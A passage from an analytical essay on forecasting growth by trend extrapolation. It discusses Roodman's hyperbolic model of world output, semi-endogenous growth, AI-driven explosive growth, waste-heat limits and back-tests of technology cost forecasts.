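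Roodman's back-test is more informative. For each of fourteen dates between 1600 and 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier figures, simulated many paths forward and found where actual output ranked among them. If the model were right, the ranks would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100%, in no particular order. Output ranked at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. It ranked low at all four dates since 1990, and in the technical paper Roodman dates the shortfall from 1960.

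The order of these errors matters more than the size of any one of them. Random shocks would push output above the forecast about as often as below it, without long runs. Three very high ranks in a row, and later a run of low ones, suggest that something missing from the equation sped up growth in the nineteenth century and slowed it in the late twentieth.

### The feedback loop and where it broke

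Economists have a mechanism that would produce hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. In 1993 Michael Kremer built a model on this. In its simplest form, P is population, A is the level of technology, and output is

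Y = A × P^a, with a < 1

The exponent is below one because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer then assumed, as Malthus had, that population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. Setting that level to 1 gives Y = P, and therefore

P = A^(1/(1−a))

Better technology ends up as more people, who are no richer than before. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage, then technology grows at a rate of gP, where g is a constant. Population then grows at a rate of

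gP/(1 − a)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so this is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1. Von Foerster's fit had given almost the same exponent, and Kremer's model gives a reason for it. Kremer tested the idea on population figures going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated the exponent at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for the data up to 1960.

Roodman illustrates the loop with an imaginary economy with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. By the same rule, a third generation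 would produce 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. Davidson argues that one part of this loop stopped operating around 1880. After the demographic transition, more output still paid for more capital and better technology, but it no longer led to more workers. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Poorer countries went through the transition later, which may be why world output fell behind Roodman's model only in the second half of the twentieth century.

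In Roodman's example, however, losing that link would not have stopped the acceleration. If labour stays at 1 and the three ordinary inputs count equally, output still goes from 1 to 3.2 to 15.5. This happens because a given amount of research always adds the same amount to technology. For growth to settle down, ideas must also get harder to find. Economists call models with this feature semi-endogenous, and a simple version is

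growth rate of technology = cR/A^β

where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, the number of researchers has to grow β times as fast. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 for the United States. At that value, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year supports technological growth of 1% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology eventually rises only with the cube root of time, and its growth rate fades towards zero.

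Semi-endogenous growth models are the strongest alternative to the hyperbola as a guide to the near future, because they explain the last century's steady growth instead of treating it as an anomaly. They derive steady growth from a research workforce that grows exponentially while ideas get harder to find. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, gets steady growth only by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate. Roodman doubts that population growth can be the ultimate source of income growth, since population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person held steady. The usual answer is that a rising share of workers went into research, but that share cannot rise forever. As population growth slows, these models predict that income growth will slow too, and Davidson considers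 stagnation this century highly plausible.

He also considers the opposite outcome plausible. If AI systems could do nearly all the work that people do, in research as well as production, an economy could turn output into more workers, as it now turns output into more factories. The loop would then run from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas. In the simplest case, the workforce grows at a rate proportional to A, so every improvement in technology makes it grow faster, and no fixed value of β can permanently hold back the acceleration. Fixed natural resources weaken the effect. One version of Roodman's model includes them and has every other input grow out of output. In that version, a constant level of output is unstable as long as β is below 10. He estimates β at about 4, using American data for 1930 to 2015 and measuring research as spending.

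The largest uncertainty in this argument is how complete the automation would be. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back the whole economy. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests of whether such a takeoff is approaching. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

Roodman's date of 2047 assumes that more output still leads to more people, as it did over the millennia from which his equation gets its acceleration. That loop has broken, and the equation has no term for AI, so it can't be used to predict when AI might restore the loop. Its growth forecast was already much too high in 2020. With B = 0.55 and a singularity 27 years away, the growth rate should have been about 1/(0.55 × 27), or 6.7%, but the average over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. An equation with the same B that starts from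 3.5% reaches its singularity around 2072, and one that starts from 2%, the recent rate in the leading economies, gets there around 2111. When Davidson made similar corrections to the full model, its median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075 in the first case and to 2110 or later in the second.

Technology may not have been feeding its own growth at all. Growth theorists normally assume that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, rises by a constant percentage each year. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by a constant amount instead. They also find that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than the exponential one. If a country's productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from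 2% to 1% after fifty years.

However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly increase in productivity stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so it could do so again. Growth could also accelerate without another step if machines could replace workers. If the workforce's growth rate is proportional to productivity, and productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, then the workforce's growth rate does too. Leaving aside limits such as land, output would grow ever faster, but it would not become infinite in finite time.

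### Rival accounts of the same history

The feedback loop explains a smooth acceleration, but the acceleration may not have been smooth. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the last two million years into periods of ordinary exponential growth. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and would then be about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 1 and 2.5 weeks.

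Hanson's model misses the historical figures by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola. The comparison is somewhat unfair because his model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has about three. Hanson also tested the method by fitting two versions of the model only to data up to 1900. The simpler version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated industry's takeover to 2060, rather than the 2020 it gives when fitted to the full data. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

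The preferred version has since proved wrong in the other direction. In a model of this type, growth at takeover is halfway between the old rate and the new one. That implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, which is closer to the actual rate than the hyperbola's 6.7% but still much too high.

By Norton's standard, Hanson needs a fact about economies that would make new modes keep appearing. He suggests that a mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and that it would then begin as a small sector already growing at the new speed. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Forecasters can look for such sectors, but two transitions are very little evidence for predicting the size and date of a third. Holden Karnofsky, in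 *A note on historical economic growth*, grants that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. He thinks that replacing smooth acceleration with separate modes would somewhat weaken the case for a future explosion but not remove it.

The data themselves are in doubt. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The most reliable series he examined, including recent archaeological ones, were at least weakly in tension with the claim. A single transition around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well.

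Roodman's test with altered ancient figures does not fully answer this objection, because it scales the old estimates up or down smoothly. It would not reveal whether scholars had filled the gaps with a pattern of growth they already believed in. But discarding the ancient figures also discards some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, as one participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay pointed out. The figures since 1500 are more reliable, and they fit continuous acceleration much better than they fit a few periods of constant growth.

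Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1). Any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He also argued that comparing how well two curves fit requires stating how the errors should behave. Any curve fits any data if the analyst attributes all the discrepancies to chance, so the analyst has to check whether they look like chance. Roodman's own model does poorly on that check, and he accepted that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis, and that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of another jump, depending on the prior.

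Their disagreement about the ancient world therefore matters more for explaining what caused growth to accelerate than for the date. Neither doubts that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution. If it did so because there were more people to have ideas, a large supply of AI researchers might well have the same effect. Garfinkel suspects that this explanation leaves out too much, such as changes in institutions, culture and sources of energy. If those were the main causes, adding researchers would be a much less reliable way to repeat the acceleration.

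Several mechanisms can fit the same growth history. This was a central issue in a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Yudkowsky complained that futurists present an abstraction as verified because it fits the past, when many others fit equally well. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One can describe this as progress per calendar year, as a return on growing investment in factories and research, or as progress per unit of thinking by human researchers.

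These descriptions imply different growth rates if the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips. If progress depends only on calendar time, the doubling time stays at two years. If each doubling takes a fixed amount of thought, and each new chip doubles the speed of thought, growth is hyperbolic and reaches a singularity after four years.

Hanson answered that abstractions are far too easy to invent. He preferred those that hundreds of researchers had tested for decades against data and against each other, such as the standard models of economic growth, and he wanted people's confidence in an abstraction to depend on how thoroughly it had been tested. This is good advice about how much to trust a new theory, but we cannot use historical data to choose between theories that disagree only about something that never varied. Throughout the period the two men discussed, the researchers were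 human and thought at about the same speed. To find out which description of Moore's law is right, we would need cases in which the speed of research changed, or a detailed account of how much of the work is thinking and how much is building factories and waiting for experiments to finish.

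## Finding where growth must stop and how far off that point is

Growth has to stop somewhere, even if the cause of past growth still operates. Critics of explosive-growth models often argue from this that the models must be wrong, because their curves end in infinite output, which is impossible. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, distinguished between a quantity eventually passing every limit and its passing "any stated bound before Christmas".

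Solow was actually criticising models of steady growth. In some models of the 1980s, output is exactly proportional to capital, which includes skills and knowledge, so an economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output grows at a constant rate forever. Solow asked what happens if the proportion is slightly off:

Y = K^(1+h)

If h is a little below zero, growth from reinvestment dies away. If it is a little above zero, capital becomes infinite at a finite date. With h = 0.05, a 20% increase in capital raises output by just over 21%, and Solow doubted that anyone could detect the difference from exact proportionality. Yet he calculated that a country like France or Germany would reach infinite output in about 200 years. He assumed that capital initially grows at 10% a year; at 2%, the same formula gives 1,000 years. With 10% initial growth, h would have to be about 0.00001 to delay infinite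 output for a million years.

Solow's objection was that the long-run prediction depends on a number nobody can measure precisely enough. This is a better objection than saying infinite output is impossible, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises it against recent models of AI and growth. But the objection only applies to the long run. With h = 0.05 and initial growth of 2%, the growth rate after fifty years is 2.1%. The model is an ordinary guide to those fifty years, even though it eventually predicts infinite output.

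### What an impossible endpoint refutes

The hyperbola Roodman fitted to world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, $1.9 quintillion eleven months later, and infinity in 2047. The 2037 figure is about seven times output in 2019, which would take growth of 11% a year. There are good reasons to doubt that figure, above all that growth has already fallen behind the curve, but the curve reaching infinity ten years later is not a reason to doubt it.

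Davidson gives a general version of this reply, that scientists expect a theory to work only within some range. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate for slower objects but fails near the speed of light. This is true, but physicists know where Newton's equations fail and by how much. Nobody knows this about a growth model, so the reply shows that failing outside some range doesn't refute the model, but it gives no reason to trust the model.

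Davidson adds that some models predict explosive growth without any infinity. If machines do all the work, output is A × K, and capital grows at the rate

sA − δ

where s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If technology, A, improves by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. If A instead reaches a physical maximum, growth settles at a constant rate, which could be very high. Suppose capital eventually produced twice its own value every year, with 25% of output reinvested and 5% of capital wearing out. The economy would then grow by 45% a year with no further technical progress, until it ran short of something else.

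Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a change of regime and compare it to a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised mathematics, the coin turns faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin also speeds up, but friction and air resistance stop it abruptly near the end. They explain the slowdown in population growth the same way. It began about 80 years before their predicted date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

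However, as with von Foerster's 4%, those last years would have contained most of the growth, so population left the curve before most of the predicted increase. A "change of regime" is also compatible with almost anything. Their scenarios include a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets followed by a new singularity. Their forecast for the Dow Jones index of American shares is easier to judge, because they expected it to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the curve was already several years early at quite ordinary values.

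### Why delays remove the infinity

The infinity also depends on treating growth as continuous, so that every gain immediately starts producing further gains. Roodman points out that real innovations take time to spread, and such delays prevent output from becoming infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the exact conditions in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI systems that help build better AI systems.

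If a quantity A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate A² per year, it is infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive only once a year, so that each year adds A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A has then grown more than three-millionfold after five years, but it remains finite in every later year.

Ord uses *generation time* to mean the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. To reach infinity by a given date, the process has to complete infinitely many trips before then, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. This requires them to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, but trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total, so they can never produce a singularity, however much each one adds. If the total is finite, each trip needs to add only one unit. The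 imaginary chip researchers who double their own speed after two years, then one, then six months meet this condition only if they can eventually design, manufacture and install a new chip in no time at all.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while, continues as a faster exponential, and eventually levels off. So accelerating growth is not evidence of an approaching singularity. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on never becomes infinite.

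Removing the infinity does not bring back ordinary growth. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, we would make a decade of progress each year. Roodman removed the infinity by adding to his model natural resources that sunlight replenishes and production uses up. In that simulation, output still takes off, but it exhausts the resources and then collapses.

Some infinite results are possible. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures. Counted in tasks, a machine that fails once in 100 scores 100, and one that fails once in 1,000 scores 1,000. A machine that never fails has an infinite score, although its success rate is only one percentage point higher than the first machine's 99%. Ord makes a similar point about the METR time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A system with an infinite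 horizon would succeed at least half the time on tasks of the kind tested, whatever their length, but it could still be bad at other things.

### How many doublings are left

To judge a finite but extreme result, a forecaster needs an estimate of the ceiling. Call the ceiling divided by the present value the *headroom*. Under exponential growth,

time to the ceiling = log₂(headroom) × doubling time

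| Headroom | Doublings | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 78 years | 9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 234 years | 26 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 467 years | 53 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 701 years | 79 years | 10.0 years |

Even a very rough estimate of a distant ceiling is useful, because the time left depends on the ceiling's logarithm. An error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only ten doublings, or about three years if the quantity doubles every four months. An error in the doubling time matters more. If the quantity doubles every eight months instead, every figure in the last column is twice as large. When the ceiling is near, an error in estimating it matters more. Pearl's limit of 200 million for the American population was little more than one doubling above the 1910 census,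 so an error of a factor of two in the limit would nearly double the time left.

The formula assumes that growth continues at full speed until it hits the ceiling. A logistic curve slows down earlier and has reached only half its ceiling on the date the formula gives.

If growth is hyperbolic, the height of the ceiling hardly affects when the curve reaches it. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and a singularity 27 years away, the curve reaches a thousand times its starting value after 26.4 years and a million times about seven months later. But by the first point it is growing at a rate of about 300% a year, so a limit on the speed of growth may well take effect before any limit on size. The evidence about speed limits is thin. Davidson notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. Bacteria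 show that complex systems can grow very fast, but they copy an existing design, whereas a growing economy also has to invent and build new things.

Growth usually has more than one limit. For AI, Ord distinguishes the limits of reasoning itself from those set by the energy and matter in one solar system, silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Progress may stall at the lowest limit, but engineers can sometimes get past a limit on one technology by switching to another. It is therefore worth working out how far off several limits are and which of them someone could raise.

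### Ordinary growth also ends in the impossible

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, extrapolates ordinary growth to an absurd outcome to argue that it must end. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, he puts the growth of American energy use since 1650 at 2.9% a year. For the world he assumes a slower 2.3% a year, a tenfold increase per century, starting from 18 terawatts (trillion watts). At that rate, UC San Diego reports, it would take 400 years for energy use to exceed all the sunlight reaching the earth and 1,300 years to exceed the sun's entire output.

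Heat would be a problem before then. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin and water boils at 373, so boiling requires the planet to radiate

(373/288)⁴ ≈ 2.8

times as much as it does now. It absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat would have to supply a further 1.8 times that amount, which is about 12,000 times present energy use. That is 13.6 doublings of 30 years each, or 409 years, in line with Murphy's figure of just over 400. Slower growth only postpones the problem. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that a planet like the earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year.

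Murphy argues by modus tollens that growth in energy use will stop, because continued growth would eventually boil the oceans. In Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation* he calls this calculation an "extrapolative foil", and *Discovering Limits to Growth*, also from Do the Math, acknowledges that American energy use left the exponential curve decades ago.

The same arithmetic can test explosive economic growth. Suppose output grows by 30% a year and each unit of output takes as much energy as now. After ten years, output is 14 times as large, and waste heat has warmed the surface by about 0.15°C, ignoring feedbacks such as melting ice. After twenty years, the warming is about 2°C. After 36 years, the surface is hot enough to boil water. The heat limit therefore allows a decade of explosive growth but rules out half a century of it on Earth, unless production comes to need much less energy.

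One way to avoid the heat is to use sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway. But if energy use keeps growing at 2.3% a year, all of that sunlight would meet demand for only about 380 years. Moving industry into space would let growth continue for longer, though Ord points out that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and at best cubic, because nothing travels faster than light.

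Economists usually object to a different assumption, that economic growth requires growth in energy use. Output is a measure of value, and a better medicine or film can be worth more without taking more energy to make. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, accepts Murphy's limit on energy but disputes his conclusion about the economy. Murphy replies that if energy use stayed constant while output grew, energy would shrink toward zero as a share of spending, although everything would still depend on it. That seems less strange given the history of agriculture, which Davidson notes was once a very large share of the economy and is now a small one in rich countries, although everyone still has to eat.

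A harder question for the economists is how much faster output can grow than energy use. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, put Murphy's physics into a growth model. From 1970 to 2022, output per person grew by 1.9% a year and energy use by 1.5%, so they assume that the heat released per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year. In their model, damage from heat eventually slows growth until output grows no faster than heat per unit of output falls, which is 0.4% a year at the historical pace. If heat per unit of output fell by more than 1.9% a year, waste heat would cause no warming and no damage.

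The dates in Curtis and Lugauer's simulations are doubtful. In their baseline, waste heat warms the planet by one or two degrees by 2100. But they put today's waste heat at about 0.1 watts per square metre, which would cause less than a tenth of a degree of warming by then if it grew by 1.5% a year. The starting level doesn't affect their long-run result, but that result assumes people don't respond to the damage, and Curtis and Lugauer themselves say that rising heat would make heat-saving inventions more profitable. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, instead let innovation depend on population. Across plausible values of their model's parameters, waste heat either limits growth within a few hundred years or never does. Waste heat therefore sets a firm limit on energy use on earth, but whether it limits economic output depends on the model's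 assumptions and parameter values.

Holden Karnofsky tried to find a limit that applies to value as well. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he calculates that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. This is not a proof, because no physical law limits how much people can value an arrangement of atoms. But it is hard to imagine what such an economy would produce, and even a large error in the limit would change the timing little. If a galaxy could support a thousand times more value than Karnofsky allows, growth could continue for only about 350 years beyond the 8,200.

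Karnofsky concludes that people should not treat steady growth as normal, since it began only a few centuries ago and cannot last another ten thousand years. He thinks this should make people more open to stagnation, explosion and collapse. It does not make any of them likely this century, because 8,200 years leaves room for a lot of ordinary growth. But it does remove a common reason for preferring exponential forecasts to hyperbolic ones, since anyone who rejects a hyperbola because it ends in something impossible has to reject 2% growth too.

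### Stein's law

The American economist Herbert Stein summed up the argument from limits: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." He was answering people who thought governments had to act immediately against trade deficits because the deficits were unsustainable. He reasoned that if the deficits were unsustainable, they would end anyway.

Stein's law can't be used to date the end of a trend, because its premise, that the trend cannot go on forever, is true whether the trend has six months left or six centuries. The headroom formula gives the latest date by which growth at the present rate must stop, but growth can slow sooner. World population growth, for example, slowed because families were having fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room.

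The limits people expect to affect the economy soonest are of this less absolute kind. The growth theorist Chad Jones, whose argument Noahpinion discusses, points to slowing population growth. The Foundation for American Innovation essay points to consumers, who have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what an automated economy makes. Some essential tasks may also resist automation, but Davidson observes that the economy already depends on a huge number of tasks and that none has yet permanently halted overall productivity.

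## Checking how well trend extrapolation has done before

Limits only show how long growth could last. To learn how long trends usually last, a forecaster can check how earlier extrapolations turned out, but the well-known ones are a bad sample. People remember spectacular failures, such as von Foerster's prediction of an infinite population, and forget modest successes, such as a five-year extrapolation of a cost curve that came within 10%. Famous successes are also a biased sample, because people picked them out after they had succeeded. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that believers in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. He looked for systematic evidence instead, but found it hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, partly because many were too vague to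 score.

Trend extrapolation is easier to test than human judgement because researchers can apply one fixed rule to old data and score every forecast, including the dull ones.

### Back-tests on the cost of technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each technology, they started from a past year and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, using only the six most recent yearly costs at that point. They took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over those six figures and continued it from the last one. They then moved the starting point forward a year at a time, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

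Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks never wear off. This gives a formula for the typical error:

standard deviation of log error = K√(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of the yearly shocks, τ is the forecast distance in years, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the bracket comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from misjudging the trend at the start. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and for longer forecasts the misjudged trend contributes more than the new shocks.

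Suppose K is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels, and the forecaster has ten years of data. Five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the typical error is a factor of e^0.41, or 1.5. Twenty years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 40 = 60 and the typical error is a factor of 3.2.

The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but their average square was about twice as large. The reason seems to be that shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a share θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. The formula becomes

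standard deviation of log error = K√(A*/(1 + θ²))

where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it makes the formula match the observed errors, which it does well for forecasts of nearly every length up to twenty years. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 0.25, so the correction relies partly on hindsight.

The table shows the typical error as a factor, again with K = 0.15.

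| Years ahead | Simple formula, 10 years of data | Corrected, 10 years of data | Corrected, 40 years of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

These errors are large, but so are the predicted changes. If a cost keeps falling by 10% a year, it will be about an eighth of its current level in twenty years. Even with only ten years of data, the corrected formula gives about a 9% chance that the cost will not have fallen at all by then. The forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the cost will be lower after two decades, but not about how much lower.

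Some of the trends in the data broke, and the observed errors reflect those breaks. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

The test is biased toward extrapolation in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole period. Someone forecasting in the middle of that period could not have known which 13 to leave out. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The back-test is therefore good evidence that established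 improvement tends to continue, but much weaker evidence about a technology that has only just begun to improve.

### Rival curves and damped trends

Forecasters can also extrapolate costs against cumulative production instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) back-tested his law on 62 technologies against five rivals, including a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind, but the choice of law mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

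The exception was a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines Wright's law with Moore's. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and his colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They attributed the poor forecasts to overfitting, in which a formula's extra flexibility lets it match accidents in the past data that do not recur.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then cost falls by about 10.6% every year, and both laws hold. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors and finds that they usually have the same sign and a similar size. Their predictions diverge when growth in production slows, because Wright's law then predicts slower progress and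 Moore's does not. Few of the back-tested technologies had reached that stage.

The largest tests of extrapolation use business and economic data. Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run competitions in which forecasters apply their methods to many data series and the organisers score the forecasts against figures they have held back. The first used 1,001 series, the third (in 2000) 3,003, and the fourth (in 2018) 100,000. In the early competitions simple methods generally did about as well as complicated ones.

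A damped trend continues the recent trend but shrinks it by a fixed proportion each year, which makes long-range forecasts less extreme. Suppose sales grew by 10 units last year and the forecast shrinks that growth by 10% each year. After five years the damped forecast has added 37 units, whereas a straight line would have added 50. After twenty years it has added 79 instead of 200, and it never adds more than 90. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie, who introduced the method in 1985, found that it was more accurate than undamped trends on the series from the first competition, and it was more accurate again in the third and fourth.

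Damping probably helps because an error in the estimated trend throws the forecast off by more each year, as the second term in Farmer and Lafond's formula shows, and shrinking the trend reduces this effect. But the competitions asked for forecasts of yearly data only six years ahead, so their results can't show how much to damp over several decades. For technology costs, forecasts up to eleven years ahead were unbiased, which suggests that a forecaster should damp the trend lightly, if at all.

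Fitting an S-curve is a riskier way to allow for a slowdown. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026) reports simulations from Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis in which standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low on average, even when the data covered 30% of the curve. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that noisier data make the bias worse. An S-curve fitted early with these methods therefore tends to forecast too little growth, though people often regard a levelling curve as the cautious choice.

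### Extrapolation against expert judgement

The alternative to extrapolating is usually to ask experts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared the two in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, using published forecasts whose dates had passed. Quantitative methods were more accurate overall and better at predicting when something would happen, but experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

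The work belonged to a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project's larger data set. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. They could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and time horizon evidently leave most of the variation in success unexplained.

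Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that in the study by Fye and her colleagues, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so an event forecast for ten years ahead could happen up to three years early or late and still count.

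Kott and Perconti's own results look far better, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1. They had ten senior US Army scientists and engineers score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from an adventure novel. But the scoring was more generous, since a technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a complete working system by 2020, even an early one, and partly correct forecasts earned partial credit. The score also left out technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. The study did not compare expert forecasts with trend extrapolation, so it cannot show which is more accurate that far ahead.

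In these studies, forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's set, those about sensors, cyber warfare and other information technologies scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were right. The suggested explanation is that computing already showed steady trends in cost and capability in 1967, which forecasters could extend. MIT's *Technology Review* predicted breakthroughs poorly, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that monitoring measured rates of improvement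 might work better.

### How often trends break

Back-tests average over many ordinary years, so a rare sudden jump barely affects their results. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For example, a thousand years of work on explosives had raised their power relative to the same weight of TNT only from about 0.5 to 2. Nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945.

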